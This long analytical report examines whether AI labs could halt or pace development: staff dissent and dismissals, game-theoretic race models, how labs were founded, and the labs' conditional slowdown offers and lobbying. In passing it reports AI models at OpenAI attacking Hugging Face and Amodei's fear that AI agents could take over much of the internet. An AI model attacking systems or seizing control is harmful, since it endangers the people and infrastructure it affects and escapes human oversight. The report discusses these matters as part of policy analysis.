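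Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there vested. He told Mills he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He expected the pressure to race would lead Anthropic to cut corners, but he had not seen it compromise safety to beat its competitors, so his resignation is better evidence of what insiders fear than of misconduct. He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on.

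Two senior researchers at Anthropic backed him publicly and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He worried about future systems and thought the risk from current ones was low. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, named commercial pressure as one reason companies kept going, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

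These remarks suggest that shares and loyalty do not silence everyone at a lab, but speaking out did not stop Anthropic from building. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) describes how Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and then published a plan to carry on. If the chief executive already accepts that the danger is serious, employees gain little by warning him. They would have to persuade him that stopping would help, or make it harder for him to continue.

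### The dismissals at OpenAI

Three weeks after Coxon resigned, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but published no details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

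The three gave their own accounts:

- **Korbak** was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the evaluator it had brought in to examine the attack on Hugging Face. He said that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. Talking to METR, he replied, was his job.
- **Wang** said the reason given to her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
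- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had coordinated this with directors and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

They also denied leaking a story about Astra to The Information. OpenAI denied abandoning its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

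Outsiders can't settle this. The researchers give specific accounts, but they are defending their reputations. OpenAI's account is vague, which could mean that its case is weak or that it is reluctant to publish personnel matters. A company developing dangerous technology needs rules about secrets, and safety researchers can break them. But Korbak and colleagues argue that the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written while they worked on it. If so, their former colleagues will struggle to know what they may tell an outside evaluator.

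That could matter for a halt even if OpenAI had good grounds for every dismissal. The researchers addressed their letter to, among others, the Safety and Security Committee, which relies on others to tell it when something is wrong. The committee's power to block a release is less useful if employees are afraid to raise concerns or to speak frankly to METR. The three asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

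### When could staff force a halt?

Staff can prevent a halt more easily than they can force one. Employees who oppose a halt can continue the same work at a rival for similar pay, but if those who want one quit, the lab carries on without them. Anthropic's voting rules have a similar bias. If Mowshowitz is right that employees can help the founders overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, they might defeat a halt that the trust wanted, but nothing suggests that they could order one.

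Staff could force a lab to halt only if enough people who are hard to replace refused to work at the same time. Suppose a lab employs 200 training specialists and needs 120 of them. If 50 refuse, the lab can continue with the other 150. It has to stop only if at least 81 refuse. The first few to refuse risk losing their jobs without stopping the work, so all 200 might want a halt and still keep working. They could solve this with a pledge that takes effect only once 81 have signed. OpenAI's staff did something similar in 2023 with their letter threatening to leave.

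The refusal would also fail if it only moved the work to another lab, so it would be most effective if specialists at rival labs made the same pledge. Failing that, employees could ask for something narrower, such as stopping one training run until an outside evaluator has examined the evidence. They would also be more likely to persuade leaders who already had doubts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. A refusal by staff might give someone in his position a reason for stopping that investors would have to take seriously.

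Staff would not need to strike if the company had already given them authority to stop dangerous work. OpenAI's August rules on pausing work after a serious alert give them a little of this authority. This is far less than the power to halt the company's training for a year, and it only helps if people use it. OpenAI's staff had seen no need to stop the suspicious test before the Hugging Face attack.

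All of this depends on the lab needing its staff, and AI systems are taking over more of their work. If automation cut the number of specialists needed for training in the example from 120 to 40, 161 of the 200 would have to refuse before training stopped. Employees who wanted to prevent a halt would lose influence too, because a lab could pause, let them leave, and later resume with AI doing most of their work. Staff who want to be able to force a halt would therefore need to organise well before their employer can replace them.

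## Did founding these labs speed up the race?

A lab finds it harder to stop when it has close rivals, because its customers and staff can move to them. If OpenAI and Anthropic created some of their own rivals, or sped them up, their founders made it harder for themselves to stop later. A new lab can also make other labs less careful and lead to dangerous systems being built sooner.

### A model of the race

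*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written two years before OpenAI was founded, models how competition might affect safety precautions. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* - *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 - *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

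Suppose lab A has a capability of 1.5, lab B has 1.2, both know these numbers, and *e* is 1. If A takes every precaution, it scores 0.5. B can then win with a safety level of 0.6, which gives it a 60% chance of success instead of nothing, so A has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. B gives up only when A's safety has fallen to 0.3, because B would then have to take no precautions just to match A's score. A then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* were 0.5, the risk would be 40%.

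If a third lab joins with a capability of 1.4, A's lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. A newcomer at 1.0 doesn't change the risk, because it is too far behind to threaten A. A newcomer at 2.0 would lead by 0.5 and reduce the risk to 50%. A new lab therefore does the most harm when it is just behind or just ahead of the leader.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when chance determines each team's capability. The table uses their formulas with *e* set to 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. At these values, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as raising its capability by 1, half the full range.

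| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and it is less likely to win with more rivals, so it has less reason to be careful. Teams knowing how they compare also adds to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by gambling, and a leader that knows a rival is close feels forced to cut corners.

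However, extra teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With *e* at 0.5 and capabilities ranging up to 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak. Armstrong and colleagues still thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. OpenAI later promised something close to this in its Charter.

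### Where real labs differ

In the model, one team wins everything, but real labs release one AI system after another and share the market. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams compete over many rounds, divide each round's income in proportion to their speed, and earn nothing in a round if they are caught being careless. Suppose there are two teams and carelessness doubles a team's speed. A careless team facing a careful one then gets two-thirds of the income instead of half. If the only drawback of precautions is lost speed, carelessness raises the team's expected income in that round only if the chance of being caught is below 25%.

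Customers may also reward AI companies directly for being careful. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued in Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026) that business customers push AI companies to offer stronger guarantees about safety and security. His company sells to those customers, so he has a reason to think well of the market. Customers also have much less reason to care about the dangers of a model that a lab uses only for its own research.

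*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) states another assumption, that higher safety standards are costly and slow a team down. This is often true, but some safety research improves a product, and a lab that does such research may speed up its rivals as well as itself.

Teams in the 2013 model also choose their precautions only once. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in each of at least five rounds. Falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. Weak teams in the model take similar risks, and the result is worrying for new labs because most of them start behind. But unlike labs, players in a short game have no safety staff and no reputation to protect.

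The finding about information may not hold for labs that could cooperate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Secrecy might therefore reduce the danger between labs that would never cooperate but increase it between labs that might. The same paper cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues which found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed, which is consistent with the older research on the number of competitors.

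The model's most important simplification is that every team has the same values, whereas the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought they would be more careful than their rivals. Suppose A, with its capability of 1.5, cares only about avoiding a disaster and refuses to let its safety fall below 0.9. It scores 0.6, so B can win with a safety level of just under 0.6. A loses the race, but the risk of disaster falls from 70% to about 40% because B can win with a higher safety level than before.

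Adding a lab C with a capability of 1.1 reverses the result. If A holds back, B still has to beat C, and because B's lead over C is only 0.1, the risk rises to 90%. A's restraint, which made the race safer with one rival, now makes it more dangerous than if A had competed as hard as the others. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone fits this case of two close rivals. A founder who hopes to be able to stop alone therefore has a reason not to add another lab near the front, or to train people who will start one.

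### How one lab led to another

In January 2014 Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google, turning down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg. According to Fortune (2026), the sale scared Elon Musk so much that he decided to start a rival with Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever left Google to co-found that rival, OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, another former Google employee, joined it too. Amodei and six colleagues later left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

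Former OpenAI staff founded further labs after the failed attempt to remove Altman. Sutskever left in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (ITPro's *OpenAI's former chief scientist just raised $1bn for a new firm*). Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left that September. She founded Thinking Machines Lab with 20 former OpenAI employees and others from Meta, Google DeepMind, Mistral and Character AI, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI alumni startups take shape*. She also recruited John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had spent only five months at Anthropic. *The OpenAI mafia* (Rollet and Davis, 2026) listed 18 start-ups founded by former OpenAI staff as of February 2026, though not all of them train frontier models.

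Distrust of an existing lab was one reason for founding OpenAI and Anthropic, and apparently Safe Superintelligence too. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, Sutskever broke with Altman because he wanted to limit OpenAI's models and prevent development fast enough to endanger the public. People recruited for their concern about safety may later leave over it and take their expertise with them, and investors have been willing to pay for that expertise.

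So far, though, the newest labs have probably added little to the pressure on the leaders. By August 2026 Safe Superintelligence had raised $7 billion and was still preparing what might be its first model. Kahn and Goldman's *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (2026) reported that several important employees of Thinking Machines, then valued at $12 billion, went back to OpenAI in January. The company first released a model for broad use that July, as Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*. Both companies compete for researchers and chips, but like the newcomer at 1.0 in the example, they are too far behind to force the leaders to cut corners. Anthropic is close enough to do that, and Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) already described it as far more developed than the newer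 start-ups.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Anthropic's future founders helped start the race in large language models while they were still at OpenAI. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. Dario Amodei helped lead the team behind both, and Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper. In January 2020, four of Anthropic's seven future founders (Amodei, Brown, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish) and several colleagues published evidence that language models improve predictably as developers add data, compute and parameters. Any competitor who read the paper could estimate how much a bigger budget would improve its own models.

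The journalist Karen Hao, who interviewed Amodei in 2019 and later wrote a book about OpenAI, reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. He argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, so that it could use its lead to make the model safe. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, apparently against his wishes. His plan depended on delaying the release, but he did not have the final say on that.

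Safety research also helped to sell the models. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, who led some of OpenAI's safety research, wanted to solve the simpler problems of controlling AI before the harder ones. He had considered testing RLHF with simulated judgements, but says Amodei persuaded him to use real people from the start (Christiano, 2023). Researchers then applied RLHF to language models, and by about 2020 they had a version that seemed ready for use in products. RLHF later made ChatGPT more helpful and less likely to embarrass OpenAI.

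GPT-3 drew a limited response from competitors. DeepMind put more resources into language models, according to Hao, but Google's leaders did not take up a proposal from Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, to pool computing power for one giant model. Meta's leaders weren't interested either, and Chinese companies treated large language models as one project among many.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed that within months. Google declared a "code red" and merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, under Hassabis. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes how a lab that had worked for years without pressure to earn money became central to Google's main products. Meta and the large Chinese technology companies also began spending heavily on AI. Anthropic had kept its own chatbot from the public in 2022 and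 did not set off this rush, but its founders had helped build the technology behind ChatGPT.

In an April 2026 interview with Cleo Abram, *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis described the result as a "ferocious commercial pressure race that everyone's locked into". He also saw benefits in the public using AI that is perhaps only three to six months behind what the labs have, because society can adjust in steps and millions of users find faults that a company's own testers would miss. Those are real gains for safety, and they might not have happened if Google had kept its models in the laboratory.

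### Would it have happened anyway?

Defenders of the founders say others were about to do the same thing, and the founders only did it slightly earlier. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017. Hassabis told Abram that DeepMind and the other leading labs were already experimenting with it when OpenAI "scaled it and put it out there". In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Google announced PaLM, a language model with about three times as many parameters as GPT-3.

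The falling price of computing would also have brought others into the race. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. At that rate, someone willing to spend a tenth of what GPT-3 cost could have afforded the same computation about six years later. Better training methods would have shortened that time by reducing the computation needed.

A late start might also have led to faster growth afterwards. Christiano argued that if labs hold back now, they can scale up faster and more abruptly later, once people realise what the technology can do. Suppose that leading labs' compute grows fivefold a year, and that without the early labs everyone would have started two years later, with a twenty-fifth of the compute that leading labs actually had by then. If the latecomers' compute then grew tenfold a year, because chips were cheap and investors eager, they would close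 the gap in under five years. Society would have had two more years before the race began, but less time to react near the end, when safety researchers would have the most to learn.

This argument assumes that the same chips would have been available after a slower start. But AI companies' orders have paid for much of the recent growth in chip production and data centres, so later labs would have had less computing capacity to buy, and some of the two-year delay would have lasted.

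Google's record doesn't fully support either side. Google had the transformer for three years without building anything like GPT-3, so having the method didn't mean a company would spend heavily on it. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China would have received $1 billion for such an expensive technology without a clear idea of its use. But Google was already training very large models, such as PaLM, before ChatGPT, though GPT-3 may have encouraged it. ChatGPT probably affected how urgently Google released and sold its models more than whether it would ever build them.

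Judging each lab separately can also hide their combined effect. Suppose any one of three labs would have been enough to start the race, and without any of them it would have begun five years later. Each founder could truthfully say that the race would have started just as early without their lab, even though the three together brought it forward by five years. Amodei and his colleagues took part in the race at two labs in succession, so they have less claim than most to this excuse.

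### Weeks or years

Christiano guessed that all his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days. Oliver Habryka, who thought RLHF had been crucial to ChatGPT's success, disagreed. Their exchange on the Alignment Forum in early 2023 contains some of the few explicit estimates of the effect of a single product.

Habryka suggested that ChatGPT would lead to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He put total investment in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so this would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano thought that increase might bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks.

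Habryka himself estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money would go more directly into building general AI than most AI spending does, and would therefore have perhaps three to five times the effect. That alone would raise Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks to between three and ten. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race enormously.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how much particular events matter. Christiano thought that language models were already much better than the public realised, and that people would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If it would have caused the same rush by itself, ChatGPT brought the rush forward by at most 15 weeks, which is near the top of Habryka's range.

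But OpenAI built GPT-4 too, so we cannot tell from these figures what would have happened if nobody had founded the company. Some critics guess that founding it brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Hassabis said that in his ideal world, the best scientists would have worked together on each step towards general AI, as physicists do at CERN, and that this might have taken a decade or two longer. Nobody was organising such a project on the necessary scale, so his figure is better read as an estimate of how much the lack of cooperation sped up the work than of how much founding OpenAI did.

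A few years seems the most plausible of these figures for OpenAI as a whole, given how long Google waited, but it is a guess. Better evidence could come from several places:

- **Google's internal plans.** Budgets and launch schedules from 2020 to 2022 would show whether it was about to release a chatbot. A planned launch in 2023 would support an estimate of months, while repeated refusals would support one of years.
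- **Spending before and after ChatGPT.** If ChatGPT had sharply accelerated training, the roughly fivefold yearly growth in training compute should have sped up after 2022. A steady rate favours Christiano's view, although without the boom investors might have refused to pay for such growth for so long.
- **Independent inventions.** Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano or OpenAI. If several had developed the method by themselves, its inventors would have made less difference.

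Habryka thought he had found some evidence of the third kind in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, became hostile to users. Relying on another writer's guess, he believed Microsoft had trained it with the next best method instead of RLHF. If so, that method was not good enough for a commercial product, and RLHF had mattered more than Christiano thought. But Microsoft had also rushed the release and connected the chatbot to a search engine, so the training method may not have caused the hostility.

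Christiano suggested that the number of people entering the field was probably more important than the weeks gained, and Habryka was especially worried about Google and Microsoft racing each other. They were probably right to stress competition when it comes to a lab's choice to halt. If every lab reaches a dangerous capability ten weeks earlier, governments have ten fewer weeks to prepare, but a lab with a six-month lead still has a six-month lead. A new competitor close behind shortens that lead, which reduces how long the lab can pause before others catch up.

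Without OpenAI and Anthropic, Google might have had a comfortable lead for years. Hassabis has said he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer, but he had sold DeepMind to Google, whose executives might have overruled him once they saw how much money AI could make. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they did not want to depend on Google's restraint, but founding it also made it harder for Google, or anyone else, to hold back alone.

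## Have labs backed a slowdown, and on what conditions?

By the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had publicly agreed that companies should build AI more slowly. Amodei and Altman had also taken some small steps on their own, but their larger offers depended on what other companies and governments would do.

### Anthropic's offer

Anthropic made its offer in June, in *When AI builds itself*. Favaro and Clark based their case for it on how much AI research Claude could already do. Anthropic regularly gives its newest model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Claude was still much weaker at choosing which problems to work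 on, but Favaro and Clark thought it might improve at that too.

Favaro and Clark wrote that slowing AI down would probably be good if done effectively. They wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that rival labs close to the frontier verifiably did the same. Their offer assumed that systems already existed to verify that developers around the world had slowed or stopped, and that nobody was secretly using the slowdown to get ahead.

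This wording leaves Anthropic a lot of room. "We expect" makes the statement a forecast rather than a promise, and Favaro and Clark didn't say how close to the frontier a developer must be to count. If six months behind is close enough, the Chinese company that makes the leading open-weight model could release Anthropic from its offer by refusing to slow down.

Verification would also be very hard. Favaro and Clark pointed out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and uses general-purpose equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations called the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Anthropic promised to research the problem and to bring policymakers, researchers and other AI companies together to discuss it. It did not offer to pause in the meantime, because it thought a pause by one lab would achieve much less. OpenAI had argued for a different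 approach in a report the day before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### What 1,300 employees asked for

On 28 July employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing such research.

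The signatories included Amodei, four of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. A copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Together, these four American companies employed 98% of the signatories, so hardly anyone from a Chinese lab can have signed. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

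The statement was brief. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that it did not call for a stop or a pause. It did not specify what capability should trigger a slowdown or how long one should last. It also committed no company to anything, although several signatories were senior enough to do so. This vagueness helps explain why so many people could sign, since people who wanted an immediate halt and people who only wanted a halt to be possible could both agree to it.

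Some signatories went further in their personal comments. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". According to Axios, Altman said the day after publication that he had discussed the need to slow AI development.

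### The first steps

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why he had come to favour a slower pace. He thought proposals to pause in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Since then, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work before models became that powerful could greatly reduce the risk.

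Amodei's plan had three parts. Each lab would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to the first part. The evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Altman said within a day that OpenAI would do the same.

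Altman and Amodei both stressed that pacing did not mean stopping. Altman accepted that OpenAI would progress more slowly than it could. He said it now wrote a "safety case", an argument that the work is safe, before any reinforcement learning run likely to make a model much more capable. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman also said labs need not wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law.

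Deciding what all the labs should limit was harder. In October Altman presented to his staff three proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it was to get every lab to agree. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026)). An inspector can check a model's perplexity, but a lab could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model more capable through reinforcement learning, so the limit would need to cover other things too.

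On 30 November both companies published new proposals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but said it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation and announced two things Anthropic was doing without a law.

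Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. It had also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and would extend the delay if its safety work wasn't ready. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), no incident had prompted the delay, and it freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, rather than 14, before a new model is used to help build its successors.

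Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated how much each measure would slow progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave these median results from his group's model:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| A 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months |
| A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks |
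| Postponing one model's main training by six weeks | 2 to 3 days |

The postponement has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated this effect, and he considered his estimates for the waiting periods highly uncertain. He still welcomed the 14-day wait, partly because it gives a lab practice at slowing down. Investors didn't seem to mind either measure. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on the day Amodei announced them, though other news may have contributed. These are real unilateral steps, but they are weak evidence of whether Anthropic would accept an expensive one.

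### When is a conditional promise enough?

Whether "we will slow down if you do" works depends on how much a lab would gain by racing while its rival slowed down. Suppose two labs, A and B, each get 4 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a lab that slows down alone gets 0. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

If racing alone pays 3:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
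| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If racing alone pays 5:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

When racing alone has a payoff of 3, each lab wants to slow down as long as the other does. The only obstacle is fear that the other will race. A lab should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will, and inspection can provide that confidence. It is harder to be confident with more rivals. If a lab has four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of slowing down, and a single racing rival is enough to spoil the slowdown, the lab should race, because the chance that all four slow down is only 41%.

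If racing alone is worth 5, a lab does better by racing whatever its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described. Even if inspectors proved that B had slowed down, A would still gain by racing, so the labs need enforcement. Suppose a law imposed a fine worth 2 on any lab that raced. Racing alone would then be worth 3, and racing together would be worth -1. Each lab would do better to slow down whatever the other did, so it would not need to trust its rival.

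Inspection can also discourage cheating if the labs make this choice repeatedly. If they choose every month and inspectors catch cheating within a month, the lab that cheats gains 1 in that month and then loses 3 in every later month, because its rival goes back to racing. This deterrent fails if a one-month head start is enough to win for good, which is possible if AI systems are building their own successors.

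The labs may also disagree about which payoff table applies to them. Suppose a lab that races alone gets 8 if all goes well and -12 if it causes a disaster. Racing alone then averages 3 if the chance of disaster is 25%, and 5 if it is 15%. Both chances are within the 10% to 25% range Amodei has given for a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. A lab slightly less worried than its rival could break an agreement that the rival would keep.

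The tables also bear on Anthropic's case against pausing alone. If the payoff for racing alone is 3, a lab can slow down first and let its rival see it. The rival then gets 4 by following and 3 by racing, so it follows. If the payoff for racing alone is 5, the rival races, and going first is a mistake. When Anthropic says that a pause by one lab would mainly change who leads, it assumes that at least one close rival would rather take the lead than follow. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to signal to China that the US is serious, and to resume slowly if negotiations fail. Neither he nor Anthropic can show how a rival would respond, because no leading lab has tried a long pause.

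American competition law is another obstacle, because it may prohibit rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of an antitrust case may deter labs even from clearly beneficial cooperation. According to an article in Lawfare, the problem is most serious for a coordinated pause. Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that labs can discuss safety. Constantin noted that the European Union has been unable to grant an equivalent waiver since it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

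*Coordinated Pausing* describes four schemes that address these problems differently. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, or accept the verdict of a single auditor who tests all their models. In the fourth, the law would require labs to test their models and to pause if they found dangerous capabilities. That would provide enforcement, and labs would not need a private agreement that might break competition law.

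### What the companies asked lawmakers for

If enforcement is necessary, the companies' record on legislation matters more than their essays. It differs considerably between the two.

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 1047**, which the governor vetoed in September 2024 | Asked for weaker enforcement, then gave the amended bill cautious support | Opposed it |
| **Federal ban on enforcing state AI laws**, which the Senate rejected in July 2025 | Opposed it | Had asked the White House for relief from state laws |
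| **California's SB 53**, which became law in September 2025 | Endorsed it | Did not endorse it, and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
| **New York's RAISE Act**, which the governor signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes | Supported the version she signed | Supported the version she signed |

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. The original version also let California's attorney general sue a developer for poor precautions before any disaster had happened. In July 2024 Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove most of that power and focus on companies whose carelessness had led to a catastrophe. The legislature made many of the changes Anthropic wanted. Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he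 was not certain. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of the state.

SB 53 requires much less. Large developers must publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, which would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised that version as too broad, though the company took no official position on it. The governor's changes removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. Both companies supported a law that made them disclose more, but neither campaigned for the stricter bill, which might have kept one of their products off the market.

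By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for more at the federal level. Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders and a bipartisan draft of a Great American AI Act appeared. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that frontier developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one independent evaluator. It also accepted "surgical" pre-emption, under which a federal safety law would override state laws on the same safety functions but leave states free to regulate everything else.

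In November Amodei went further, wanting the government to be able to block a dangerous model's training and internal use as well as its release. This would give the government more power to act before a disaster than Anthropic had been willing to accept in 2024. He also wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go beyond it in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with him on both state laws and lawsuits.

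Amodei called these principles an early outline, so supporting them requires nothing of Anthropic until somebody writes them into a bill. He was more specific about China. Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei asked Congress to pass, the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, all of which aim to keep advanced chips or chipmaking equipment out of China. This order of priorities is reasonable, since a larger American lead would make it safer for American labs to slow down, but the bills he backed by name would mostly restrict other companies.

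Anthropic and Brockman have also put political money behind different sides. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, is about five hours of the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but a large sum in a congressional campaign. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The money was the Brockmans' own, not OpenAI's, and wanting one national rule is consistent with opposing fifty different state rules. But Brockman, who signed OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence, had also funded a campaign against one of the few legislators who had passed any limits.

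### Marketing, an impossible condition, or a real offer?

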